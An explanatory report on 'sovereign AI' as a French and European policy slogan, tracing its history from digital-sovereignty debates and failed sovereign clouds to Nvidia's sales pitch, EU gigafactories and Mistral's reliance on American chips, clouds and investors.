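# "Sovereign AI" as a French and European policy slogan, and its critics

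## What does "sovereign AI" mean, and where did the phrase come from?

"Sovereign AI" (in French, *IA souveraine*) is the claim that a country, or a bloc such as the European Union, should have artificial intelligence models and computing power that it controls. French and EU leaders use the phrase to argue that Europe relies too heavily on American technology companies and needs European alternatives. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that run AI, uses the same phrase when it sells those chips to governments. Nvidia and these leaders mean different things by "control". French supporters of sovereign AI also disagree among themselves about what it means, partly because an AI service has many parts and a country can control some of them without the others.

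### The AI stack

Engineers picture those parts as layers of an "AI stack", with chips at the bottom. To train a large model, a company runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts billions of numbers along the way. This takes thousands of specialised chips, called GPUs, working together. Answering users' questions afterwards takes more of the same chips. The industry calls this computing power "compute". Nvidia designs the leading GPUs in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. ASML gives Europe one strong position in the supply chain, but Europe has few others. *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found very little hardware industry left in Europe and judged technological autonomy hard to achieve at this level.

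The layer above the chips consists of the data centres that house and cool them and the power stations that supply the electricity. The next layer is cloud software, which divides a pool of machines among many customers, stores their data and controls who can use what. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate this layer, and the industry calls companies of their size hyperscalers. The Cour des comptes points out that AI has made the cloud more important, because few organisations want to own the computing power that a model needs only some of the time.

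The model is a file of trained numbers, called "weights". A company can keep that file on its own servers and sell access to it, as OpenAI does with its main models, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without relying on the company. Applications, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarises case files for a ministry, are built on top of the model and are the only layer most people see.

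### Four meanings of "sovereign"

A politician who calls an AI system sovereign may mean that it is located in Europe, that Europeans own it, that only European law applies to it, or that it would keep running if a foreign supplier withdrew.

Location is the easiest of these criteria to check, but also the weakest. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) notes that where a cloud data centre is located may matter little to its customers, because one country's laws can apply to machines in another. The usual example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

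Ownership matters to people who think companies take on the outlook of their home country. Cédric O, then France's digital minister, told deputies in 2020 that a company with a European head office and a European boss differs from an American one in its culture, its values and the influence governments have over it. His remark appears in a 2021 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

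French officials have worked out the legal meaning most fully. At a 2021 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, Servane Augier of the French cloud company 3DS Outscale said that nobody subject to the CLOUD Act can claim to be sovereign. Augier had a commercial interest in this view, but the French state has adopted much the same position for its most sensitive data. Its security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, requires protection against non-European law.

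Continuity of service is a separate worry, because a supplier can cut off a customer without anyone reading the customer's data. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that he lost accounts, bookings and the use of payment cards overnight, and that Google confirmed to a parliamentary inquiry that he could no longer use its services. Cutting off a whole country would be a far larger step than cutting off one man, but the case shows that a supplier's withdrawal is a real possibility.

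Suppose a French open-weight model, such as one from the Paris company Mistral AI, runs on Nvidia chips in a data centre near Paris. It passes the location test. It does fairly well on ownership if the data centre's operator is French, though Nvidia owns the chip design. The legal test depends almost entirely on the operator. If the same model ran on the same chips in an American hyperscaler's Paris data centre, the data would come within reach of the CLOUD Act.

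Open weights do a good deal to protect continuity of service if the model's maker cuts off the operator, but they don't help if the chipmaker does. If Nvidia stopped deliveries tomorrow, the chips already installed would keep working, and so would the model, since nobody can recall a file that the operator has already copied. But the operator could not replace broken chips, expand, or count on updates to Nvidia's software. The system would easily survive the first month but might be in serious trouble after a few years. By contrast, a ministry that rented a closed American model over the internet could lose access within an afternoon.

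The French state's own AI tools look much like this example. Stéphanie Schaer, who heads the state's digital directorate, told the parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that the directorate was building a shared AI base with Outscale for computing and with Mistral (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). She listed graphics cards (GPUs) among the dependencies that ministries still had to tackle. Her staff apply two tests in practice: immunity from extraterritorial law (a law that binds a country's companies abroad) and the ability to replace any component with an alternative. The first test is the legal meaning of sovereignty, and the second, which GPUs fail, is close to continuity.

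### From *souveraineté numérique* to the sovereign cloud

The French were debating digital sovereignty, or *souveraineté numérique*, long before anyone applied the word "sovereign" to AI. The older term means a state's ability to decide for itself how the digital systems it relies on are run and under whose law. Bernard Benhamou, a former French internet negotiator, told deputies under oath in April 2026 that its earliest known use is in the closing sentence of a 2006 article he wrote with Laurent Sorbier for the journal *Politique étrangère* (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 19*, 2026). He has a personal stake in that claim, though the deputies' 2021 report also starts its history with the article. *Sovereignty and Digital Networks* (Benhamou and Sorbier, 2006) had a rather narrow concern, the running of the internet itself, and in particular American control of the domain name system.

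Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock, popularised the term "digital sovereignty". He defined it as mastery of "our destiny" on computer networks, as quoted in *La nouvelle donne numérique* (Blandin, 2016). His argument was as much about jobs and wealth as about spying. The cover of his 2014 book, *La souveraineté numérique*, warned that globalisation had devastated the working classes and that the internet would devour the middle classes.

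In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance. Auditors at the Cour des comptes date real awareness of the problem in France to that moment. A national conference on digital sovereignty followed in 2014, and Benhamou's Institut de la souveraineté numérique was set up in 2015 to contribute to the debate. A 2016 law raised the possibility of a "Commissariat" for digital sovereignty, but the government never created one. In 2022 the finance ministry added "industrial and digital sovereignty" to its name.

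The French state had already backed a plan for a *cloud souverain*, called Andromède, in 2011. In a written question to the government that year (*Question écrite n° 119124*), the deputy Jean-Christophe Lagarde said that Orange, Thales and Dassault Systèmes would form a French cloud giant with €135 million of public money and €150 million of private money. Customers would escape the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law that then caused most concern. The partners fell out. According to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*, the state eventually divided its money between two rivals, Cloudwatt, which belonged to Orange and Thales, and Numergy, which belonged to the telecoms company SFR and the computer maker Bull.

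Both launched in 2012 and neither found enough customers. *Sovereign cloud*, by Cloud Temple, a French cloud company with an interest in the same market, says the state's stake in each was €75 million. It also says the two had promised combined sales of nearly €1 billion for 2017, and that Cloudwatt announced sales of €2 million for 2014. Orange bought out its partners in 2015 and closed Cloudwatt in early 2020.

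Cloudwatt had French servers and French owners and was subject to French law, so it would easily have passed three of the four tests. It failed because hardly anyone wanted the service. None of the four tests covers demand, and French officials have been wary of the same problem since. Dassault Systèmes, which had left Andromède early on, did better on its own and now owns Outscale, the company that supplies computing for the state's AI.

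### European sovereignty, Gaia-X and Brussels

Emmanuel Macron took the argument from France to Europe in his Sorbonne speech of 26 September 2017, when he called for a sovereign Europe and named digital technology as one of the keys to it. Three days later EU leaders held their first summit devoted entirely to digital issues, as the entrepreneur Tariq Krim notes in Annales des Mines' *La souveraineté numérique* (2023). Macron's early digital policy had a different emphasis, though. Institut Thomas More (2025), a think tank critical of his record, describes 2017 and 2018 as the "start-up nation" period and says regulation took over only from 2018. By September 2019 his finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, was telling the Senate that national sovereignty depended on the capacity to build digital sovereignty (quoted in CIO Online's *La souveraineté numérique, un enjeu majeur trop négligé*).

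The best-known product of this period was Gaia-X. The German government presented the project in October 2019, and Le Maire and his German counterpart, Peter Altmaier, launched it in June 2020. It was meant to set common rules and technical standards, not to create a European Amazon. Customers would be able to combine services from many European providers and leave any one of them without much difficulty. The project then admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei as members, and the French cloud company Scaleway left in 2021. Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that Gaia-X seems to have failed to deliver.

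The European Commission preferred "technological sovereignty". Its digital strategy of February 2020 explained the term as resilient data infrastructure and networks, less dependence on other parts of the world for the most crucial technologies, and Europe's ability to set its own rules. Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, quotes that passage and finds "digital sovereignty" in a European Parliament briefing from five months later.

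European public bodies also began using the new vocabulary when they bought software. Sarkar collected 22 cases from 2005 to 2025 in which such bodies decided to leave a dominant product. Of the 15 before 2020, only one, in Barcelona, gave digital sovereignty as a reason; most cited cost or the difficulty of leaving a supplier. Six of the seven since then cited sovereignty. Sarkar chose the cases by hand, so the proportions prove little, but the selection alone is unlikely to explain such a sharp change. It is harder to tell whether the buyers' motives changed too, since several of the later ones still mentioned cost.

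AI entered this debate as one of several technologies considered critical for digital sovereignty. In October 2020 Thomas Courbe, the senior official for industry at the French finance ministry, listed it alongside semiconductors, supercomputing, the cloud and cybersecurity. ChatGPT appeared two years later, and AI soon became the most prominent of these. In January 2023, *Quelle souveraineté numérique* (Lemoine, 2023) already treated cloud, data and AI as a single question.

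### Nvidia's version

Nvidia executives were using "sovereign AI" with investors by November 2023, when Colette Kress, the finance chief, said that many countries were recognizing the need for their own AI infrastructure. In February 2024, Jensen Huang, the chief executive, appeared on stage with the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He argued that every country needs to own the production of its intelligence, because a nation's data holds its culture, history and common sense, and it should not leave others to refine that data and sell it back. That May, Kress told investors that revenue from sovereign AI, which had been zero the year before, could approach the high single-digit billions of dollars in the current financial year.

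Huang is right that a model trained mostly on English text handles other languages and customs less well, and a government may reasonably want to do something about it. But he places sovereignty in the data and the model, and treats the chips as something a country simply buys. Bellanger and Benhamou had instead started from the problem of dependence on American companies.

The two uses of the phrase met in France through companies such as Scaleway and Mistral. Scaleway, which had left Gaia-X over its American members, was one of the examples Kress gave investors in November 2023. It was by then building an AI cloud on Nvidia chips. Nvidia also invested in Mistral, and in July 2024 the two companies released Mistral NeMo, an open-weight model they had built together. By June 2025, when Huang appeared beside Macron at the VivaTech fair in Paris, a French politician and an American chip seller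 could both use the phrase on the same stage without contradicting each other.

The French conceded less than it may seem, because their officials had already largely given up on hardware. The Cour des comptes, which has no commercial stake in the matter, describes digital identity and software applications as areas where the state can achieve sovereignty, but settles for a high level of trust in the equipment the state buys. Huang's offer is compatible with this narrower goal, since it already accepts that the government will buy its chips abroad. The difficulty is that "sovereign" now describes a smaller ambition than it once did.

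### A vague word

Scholars have complained about the vagueness for years. Ruohonen and colleagues call digital sovereignty "regrettably vague", and Sarkar cites research on how that ambiguity lets very different actors use the term strategically. Julien Nocetti, who edited the Annales des Mines issue, points out that China and Russia have long understood digital sovereignty as control over information, including what people write online, which is not what the Commission means by it. Some lawyers object to the word "sovereignty" itself. One text in a bibliography from DICE (2024), a French law research centre, calls it rash to connect a microprocessor with the power of the state, and suggests that the term really describes the reverse of sovereignty, the many ways digital technology calls state power into question.

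Others have tried to measure sovereignty. In 2025 the Commission published a scale for cloud services with eight dimensions. Its top score requires complete EU control, EU law alone and no critical dependency outside the EU, which, taken literally, rules out any AI service that runs on Nvidia chips. Ruohonen and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies the share of a system that sits with one cloud provider, the difficulty of leaving that provider and the reach of foreign law, each scored from 0 to 1. Further factors cover the likelihood and impact of a disruption and the Commission's remaining dimensions, including supply chains. Because the formula multiplies every factor, a system beyond the reach of foreign law scores zero risk even if every chip in it comes from a single American supplier.

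## Who uses the slogan, and what do they promise?

Since mid-2025, French and German ministers, the European Commission, Nvidia and Mistral have made promises in the name of AI sovereignty. Some involve public money, many rely on private investors, and most were still plans in December 2026.

### VivaTech, June 2025

Jensen Huang opened the 2025 fair on 11 June with a talk of almost two hours. He announced that Nvidia and Mistral would build a cloud computing platform, Mistral Compute, with 18,000 of Nvidia's high-end Blackwell chips. He also discussed the plan on stage with Emmanuel Macron and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive.

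Huang made much the same case as he had in Dubai. A country can outsource many things, he said, but "outsourcing all of your intelligence makes no sense", according to PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership* (2025). Macron called the deal a "game-changer, because it will increase our sovereignty", according to AFP's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025). He said France would work with Chinese, American and Korean suppliers as long as it did so by choice and did not depend on them. He also wanted France to "go upstream" and make its own chips.

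Mensch described the new platform as "completely independent", but he also made the narrower claim that customers would no longer be relying "for your AI workload on certain of the US providers". He presumably meant the hyperscalers and not the American company that makes the chips, since its head was sitting beside him.

Macron had helped find those customers. Huang told the audience that he had asked for the support of France's largest companies and that Macron had phoned them himself. Pascal Brier of Capgemini, a consultancy that works with both Nvidia and Mistral, was less optimistic. He said in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia's pitch for sovereign AI resonates with EU leaders* that hyperscalers were spending $10 billion to $15 billion a quarter on infrastructure, and asked who in Europe could afford that.

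Before the fair, Macron's office said that Europe hosts less than 5% of the world's computing power but consumes 20%. Huang promised to raise Europe's AI computing capacity "by a factor of 10" in two years. That would not necessarily close the gap, because other regions are also adding capacity, and Europe's share would stay the same if theirs grew tenfold too.

The tenfold figure in the slides for Nvidia's *GTC Paris 2025 Keynote* (2025) is a projection for 2024 to 2026, and it appears to count arithmetic operations, not chips. The number of chips appears to grow a little more than threefold. Nvidia seems to have rated its older chips on 16-bit numbers, the next generation on 8-bit numbers and Blackwell on 4-bit numbers. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so the count rises even where the amount of silicon doesn't. Shorter numbers are less precise but often good enough for running a finished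 model, so the extra capacity is real for that purpose.

Mistral has built at least part of what it promised. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch told deputies on 12 May 2026 that Mistral often installed 40-megawatt clusters, had a 25-megawatt cluster in Sweden and planned an 80-megawatt site in France for 2027. He also said the company owned the largest computing cluster in France. At his rule of thumb of 2 kilowatts per GPU, 18,000 chips would draw 36 megawatts, about as much as one of the 40-megawatt clusters. Much of the first phase therefore plausibly exists, though the similar size doesn't prove it.

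### Berlin and the gigafactories

France and Germany took up the theme at a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, wants a "European preference" in AI, cloud services and other strategic technologies. She told deputies in May 2026 that the two governments were still working on criteria for it, such as the location of a supplier's head office, its data and the staff who run the service (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). A French cloud company that relies on Nvidia chips could meet all three of these criteria. A preference of this kind needs little new public money, because it redirects purchases that buyers would make anyway.

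The European Commission has a far more expensive plan for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. It announced four in February 2025, at a cost of $20 billion. Huang's slides that June showed five, and the tender that opened on 30 July 2026 allows for up to seven. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that an informal call for interest drew 77 proposals.

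ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the combined public contribution from the EU and national governments at up to €10 billion, and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, the EU itself could give up to four projects as much as €500 million each and three larger ones up to €1 billion each, which adds up to at most €5 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion is committed and that the chips will still be American.

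Public bodies will pay by buying computing time from the finished sites. This gives the builders a dependable customer, but they must still raise most of the construction money themselves.

No gigafactory exists yet, and the EU has not chosen who will build one. *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, said the tender would open in "February 2026 or later". It opened five months after February. Bids were due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU extended the deadline a week beforehand. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

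The sites would also be smaller than their name suggests. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion over five years. At that price, €30 billion would pay for roughly 0.7 gigawatts across all seven sites. Mistral alone hopes to have 1 gigawatt by 2029, and Mensch thinks even that is not enough.

### VivaTech 2026 and the €655 million

When VivaTech opened in June 2026, the United States had just ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the company had switched them off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, describes sovereignty as the "one obsession" of both the fair and that week's G7 summit at Evian. At VivaTech, France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty and argued that the time to build it was now (Euronews, *France and Germany call for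 European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026), though such a call doesn't commit either government to any spending.

The day before the fair, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had announced €655 million of additional public investment in AI through France 2030, the state's innovation programme. The money was for infrastructure, computing power, research and companies. "We cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers," he said, as Landauro (2026) reports in *France to invest €655 million in AI, set up common chatbot*.

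Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard* (2026) called the sum derisory beside the hundreds of billions Americans are spending. It is small for infrastructure. If the government spent every euro on data centres, it would get about 15 megawatts at Mensch's price, less than Mistral has in Sweden. The money could do more in research grants or early funding for start-ups, where a few million euros make a difference.

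A far larger French figure, the €109 billion announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, cannot be mostly state spending. Nvidia describes this investment as part of France 2030, but Le Hénanff put the whole of that programme, which also covers areas well outside AI, at €54 billion of public money. One of the summit's flagship projects, a campus of data centres at Fouju near Paris, was still going through its public inquiry in May 2026, and archaeologists were excavating the site.

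Lecornu's most visible promise was a chatbot for civil servants, which he called "sovereign". After a trial with 10,000 staff, the government began rolling it out on 16 June to one million of the state's 2.6 million staff. It runs on Mistral's models, and the government expected installation to cost around €700,000, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). That is about 70 cents per person, excluding running costs. Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026) reports that Lecornu also promised a public health assistant on the national health insurance website by the end of 2026.

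In July a deputy, Antoine Valentin, asked the government where it would host the chatbot and whether the host had the SecNumCloud label, complaining in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* that the government had not made this public. Stéphanie Schaer's testimony in April pointed to Outscale as the host. If the finished service runs there, that would answer much of his concern. Weak demand may be the harder problem, as it was for Cloudwatt. In September the state arranged for Mistral engineers to work inside ministries, but *Après le piratage des impôts, des ingénieurs de Mistral vont s'installer* (Bada, 2026) reports that civil servants prefer ChatGPT.

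The rest of the €655 million is harder to trace. On 18 June the government named 28 winners of a France 2030 competition called "Pionniers de l'IA". But it had launched the competition the previous September, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2026), so the winners are weak evidence that the new money was being spent. A separate scheme to get public bodies and large companies to buy from French start-ups had passed €2 billion in orders by then, according to La French Tech (2026). That total includes both public and private orders and isn't limited to AI.

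The state's record with earlier AI plans is uneven. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes credited the state with visible progress on generative AI and computing infrastructure. But Valentin quotes the auditors as finding that it had done little or nothing about several other priorities, including training and the spread of AI through the economy. The post of national AI coordinator was vacant for eight months, until March 2026.

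### Nvidia's European investments

Huang was back in Paris on 13 October 2026 and said Nvidia would announce $2 billion of new European investments within a week, on top of $8 billion over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*. Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026) reported a total of "almost $10 billion", which seems to include the $2 billion that was still only planned.

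The money comes from Nvidia, not taxpayers. Huang also named four French start-ups that would receive new funding: Doctolib (healthcare software), Genesis AI (robotics), Pigment (business planning) and Entalpic (new materials). These companies mostly build products with AI, so the investment may well help France's technology industry without giving it control over any chips or clouds. If Nvidia takes shares in return, the start-ups will also do slightly worse on the ownership test.

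### The trade argument

Speaking under oath, Mensch gave the Assemblée nationale three reasons for Europe to have its own AI. He has an obvious interest, since he also asked for public demand to go to companies like his, but that doesn't affect whether his reasons are sound.

The first was money. He said Mistral spends the equivalent of 10% of its wage bill on using AI, and he expects all of Europe to reach that level within three or four years. He put Europe's total at about 1 trillion a year, presumably in euros. If Europe imported all of it, he argued, its trade deficit would grow by the same amount, and foreign companies would invest the proceeds in research elsewhere.

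Mistral is a poor sample for an estimate like this because it has about 1,000 staff and makes the technology itself. Mensch conceded that it adopts AI "a bit faster" than others, but the difference is probably larger than that. Hospitals and building firms spend much of their wage bill on physical work, and the French state has just equipped a million people with a chatbot for 70 cents each.

His figures are also inconsistent. If 1 trillion is 10% of Europe's wage bill, his later forecast amounts to 80% of it. He said later in the hearing that Europe would need 400 gigawatts of computing, which would bring in about 8 trillion a year. This larger total is very hard to believe. It assumes 1 kilowatt of GPUs per person, so 400 gigawatts would serve 400 million people, nearly the entire population of the EU, including children and pensioners.

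The worry is still reasonable, even though the arithmetic is wrong. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, cited an estimate by Cigref, a French association, that Europe's digital dependence already sends about €264 billion to the United States each year. If AI came to cost a quarter of what Mensch's lower figure implies, and Europe imported all of it, that amount would nearly double. In practice, some of the money would stay in Europe, since an American company with a data centre in France has to pay for French electricity, which Mensch puts at about 10% of the total cost. Some money would also leave if Europeans bought from Mistral, because Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia.

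### Security of supply, and culture

Mensch's second reason was that a foreign supplier, or its government, might refuse access. He was thinking mainly of defence, since armies now use AI for intelligence and battlefield decisions. He also said it was unthinkable for Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, to scan the French army's code. A month later, the Anthropic cut-off made the argument about access much easier to make. Lecornu said France should not depend on partners who are "capable of turning off the access tap".

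This seems the strongest of the three reasons, and it requires less of Europe than the trade argument does. To keep hospitals and armies running through a cut-off, Europe needs a good enough model and computers to run it on, but it doesn't need to match the best American model or win most of the European market. To hold down a trade deficit of the size Mensch describes, it would need an industry that ordinary companies choose to buy from every day.

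Mensch's third reason was culture. He said that models shape language, ethics and the way people picture the world, and that a Europe without its own models would have to live with choices and biases from the United States and China. He admitted that this did not directly concern Mistral, because its consumer business is not significant. That is a serious limitation, because if most people in France put their questions to ChatGPT, a French model that helps a bank process its paperwork will do little for French culture.

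The cultural argument does not require a European company either. Huang also made it, and he proposed that European developers adapt Nvidia's open Nemotron models to local languages and customs. Nvidia planned to offer the adapted models through Perplexity, an American search company.

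## How much does Europe's "sovereign" AI still depend on the United States?

Mistral is the best test of this dependence because no other European company covers as many layers of the AI stack. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral's announcement of its September 2026 funding round, calls the company the only one in the world building the "full stack" that customers need to stay in control. The stack it describes includes models, infrastructure, compute and products, but not chips. The announcement also defines sovereignty by four conditions: data stays inside the customer's organisation, customers can adapt the models, compute is private and predictable, and customers can audit the finished system. A company can meet all four while buying every chip from one foreign supplier.

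### Chips

In 2025, Mistral planned for 18,000 Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it took on its first debt, $830 million, to buy 13,800, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). These are probably in addition to the 18,000, because Nvidia says those are already running and describes the site for the 13,800, at Bruyères-le-Châtel south of Paris, as a new 44-megawatt data centre. If so, Mistral has ordered about 32,000 Nvidia chips in all.

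The lenders are mostly European. Linklaters, the law firm that advised them, lists five French institutions, including the state investment bank Bpifrance, alongside HSBC and Japan's MUFG. The loan is "limited recourse", which means that if Mistral fails to pay, the banks can claim the project's equipment and income but little else. Mistral's law firm, Gide, says the loan consists of $720 million and €94 million, so Mistral owes most of it in dollars.

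The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip. Arthur Mensch's rules of thumb, 2 kilowatts per chip and $50 billion per gigawatt over five years, imply a full cost of about $100,000 per chip, so the banks are covering perhaps three-fifths of it.

Gide also mentions that Mistral will make some of the new capacity available to Nvidia. Nvidia is thus Mistral's supplier, one of its shareholders and one of its customers. This probably reassured the banks, since Nvidia can pay its rent, but it makes Mistral depend on Nvidia commercially as well as technically. Mistral could buy from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, but AMD is also American.

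### Data centres and clouds

Mistral has more control over its data centres, though it doesn't build them alone. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that the company buys and connects the servers, while partners handle the buildings, transformers and cooling. New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026), an AFP report, says Mistral is putting €4 billion into data centres, with one running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. Mensch had spoken of the Swedish cluster in May as something Mistral already had, so he may have been counting it before it was finished.

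Mistral is aiming for 200 megawatts by 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030, a year later than Mensch told deputies. At his price, €4 billion pays for about 90 megawatts, so the company will need a lot more money, some of which will come from Microsoft.

Microsoft and Mistral announced a "multibillion-dollar" agreement on 21 July 2026. *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as Microsoft funding Mistral's expansion without taking new shares. The companies' joint statement (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026) reads more like a lease, in which Microsoft commits to using part of Mistral's European capacity. That capacity will grow by thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Neither company has said how much of it Microsoft will use.

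Ten weeks earlier, Mensch had warned deputies that American companies would take up France's spare electricity within two years and leave none for European ones. Renting machines to Microsoft is in tension with that warning. But he had also said that he could borrow and build faster if he had customers committed for years ahead. Microsoft is such a customer, though the chips it rents aren't available to anyone else.

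This dependence also exposes data to American law. When Microsoft runs its customers' work on machines operated by Mistral, a French company, Microsoft still controls the data, so American authorities can demand it from Microsoft.

Mistral has also relied on American clouds for its own services. An earlier partnership with Microsoft gave it access to the Azure cloud for developing its models. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, tracked Mistral's contract terms and found that in February 2025 the company added the United States to the places where it handled personal data on Google's cloud. It had previously used only Ireland. Mistral also narrowed its promise to notify customers, so it no longer had to tell them about such changes.

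Since August 2026, Mistral has let customers choose whether their requests are processed in Europe or the United States, although its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* allows for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors elsewhere. Most of its customers avoid the issue by running the models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. A bank can use a Mistral model without depending on an American cloud if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it uses the model through Microsoft's Copilot.

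Mistral's head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told deputies that a cloud should count as sovereign only if its data never comes under American jurisdiction. The 2025 Google arrangement would not have met that standard.

### Who owns Mistral?

Antoine Valentin, the deputy who asked where the government would host its chatbot, also wrote that Mistral's main investors are non-European. Mensch had given a different impression under oath in May 2026. Asked whether Americans could buy the company, he replied that venture capital funds held less than 30% of it. He said he would gladly have taken European funds but that there weren't any. That was an exaggeration, since Mistral's own investor list includes the French funds Eurazeo and Korelya.

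In its September round, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion, so the new shares make up about 14% of the company. Venture funds held just under 30% before the round. They would now hold just under 26% if they had bought none of the new shares, and about 40% if they had bought all of them. Their actual share is between the two, because Samsung led the round but several venture funds also bought shares, including the American funds a16z, General Catalyst and Lightspeed.

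However, Mensch's figure leaves out some foreign shareholders. Nvidia is a company, not a venture fund, and the American asset manager BlackRock joined in September. Roughly ten of the 23 investors that Mistral names are American, but the announcement doesn't list their shareholdings, so this count is weak evidence of who owns most.

Two of the largest recent investments in Mistral were at least partly European. The Dutch company ASML led the previous round, of €1.7 billion, and took a stake of about 11%. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad, co-led the September round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Valentin is right that Mistral has needed a lot of foreign money, but ASML's stake makes his claim about the "main" investors doubtful. Nothing published suggests that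 Americans hold a majority.

Dependence on foreign capital is also weaker than dependence on foreign chips. A minority shareholder can collect its share of the profits but can't stop deliveries or switch anything off. A foreign buyer that wanted control would need the French government's approval, because France screens foreign investment in AI.

### Campus IA

The campus at Fouju, east of Paris, depends much more on foreign money. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy whose constituency includes the area, told the hearing that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, had put in 35 billion and that Nvidia was a partner. He said the site, on 100 hectares of farmland, would need 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts, about as much as the Flamanville nuclear plant supplies.

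Mistral has taken a small stake and will rent some of the space, a role Mensch called "very minor". Another part of the site will serve the hyperscalers, so France's best-known sovereign AI project will supply computing power to the companies that sovereign AI is supposed to free France from.

He defended the foreign money by saying that France has no large pension funds and nobody in Europe's capital markets can invest on this scale, so the alternative was to build nothing. He seemed satisfied with the safeguards, pointing out that Bpifrance has a seat on the board. That seat gives the French state information and some influence, but not the power to decide who rents the machines. Mensch acknowledged that European law makes this hard to control, because access to electricity must be neutral between companies.

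France's spare electricity averages about 9 gigawatts by his estimate. A site of this size would use roughly a sixth of it.

### Where the money goes

By Mensch's figures, a one-gigawatt site costs $10 billion a year over five years and brings in about $20 billion a year from customers. Europe gains from owning the company that operates the site because that company keeps about half the revenue as gross profit, which it can use for research.

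Electricity is about 10% of the cost, or $5. Most of the other $45 pays for equipment. Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that Nvidia's share of a gigawatt site costing $50 billion to $60 billion was about $35 billion. If that proportion holds here, Nvidia gets $30 to $35 of the customers' $100, and the rest of the $45 goes on buildings, cooling, other hardware and staff.

If Mistral runs the site, Europe keeps the gross profit, the electricity money and some of the construction work, which is well over half of the total. If an American company runs it, Europe keeps only the electricity money and the construction work, perhaps $10 or $15. Mensch told deputies that 90% of the value would leave a Europe that supplied only energy. His figure is a share of costs, and as a share of what customers pay it would be 95%.

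The 50% margin is his own estimate for a company working at full scale, which Mistral isn't yet, and renting bare machines to Microsoft probably earns less than selling finished AI services. But even a much lower margin would leave a large sum in Europe. The operator's nationality therefore matters more to the trade balance than the chips' nationality does, though almost the reverse is true for security of supply.

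### The wider European picture

Few European companies are in Mistral's position. Valentin wrote that three American providers control about 70% of the European cloud market. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, gave the same estimate in 2025 and put the combined share of all European providers at about 15%. Mensch told deputies that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from hyperscalers, but that category is broader than cloud, and he gave no source.

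The parliamentary inquiry that heard Mensch filed its report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), on 8 July 2026. The deputies questioned witnesses under oath and examined ministries and companies of vital importance in detail, and dependence across the economy more broadly. The report is not neutral. Its introduction has a heading about the American technology giants "in the MAGA era", and its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, is a Green deputy. But several of its findings are less alarming than that suggests.

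French ministries buy most of their specialised applications from French suppliers. They host most of their data themselves and mainly use European hosts for the rest. They depend on American companies mostly for general-purpose software: Microsoft for operating systems and office work, Oracle for databases and VMware for dividing up servers. The deputies also found that American companies host some critical applications. They were more worried about state-owned companies, which they found were systematically using non-European clouds.

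The deputies estimated that French public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European companies and could already replace €1 billion of it. They present the spending total as an attempt at an estimate, and replacing software can require a lot of retraining and rewriting. But the gendarmerie, which they cite as an example, has shown that a large French public body can run on open-source software.

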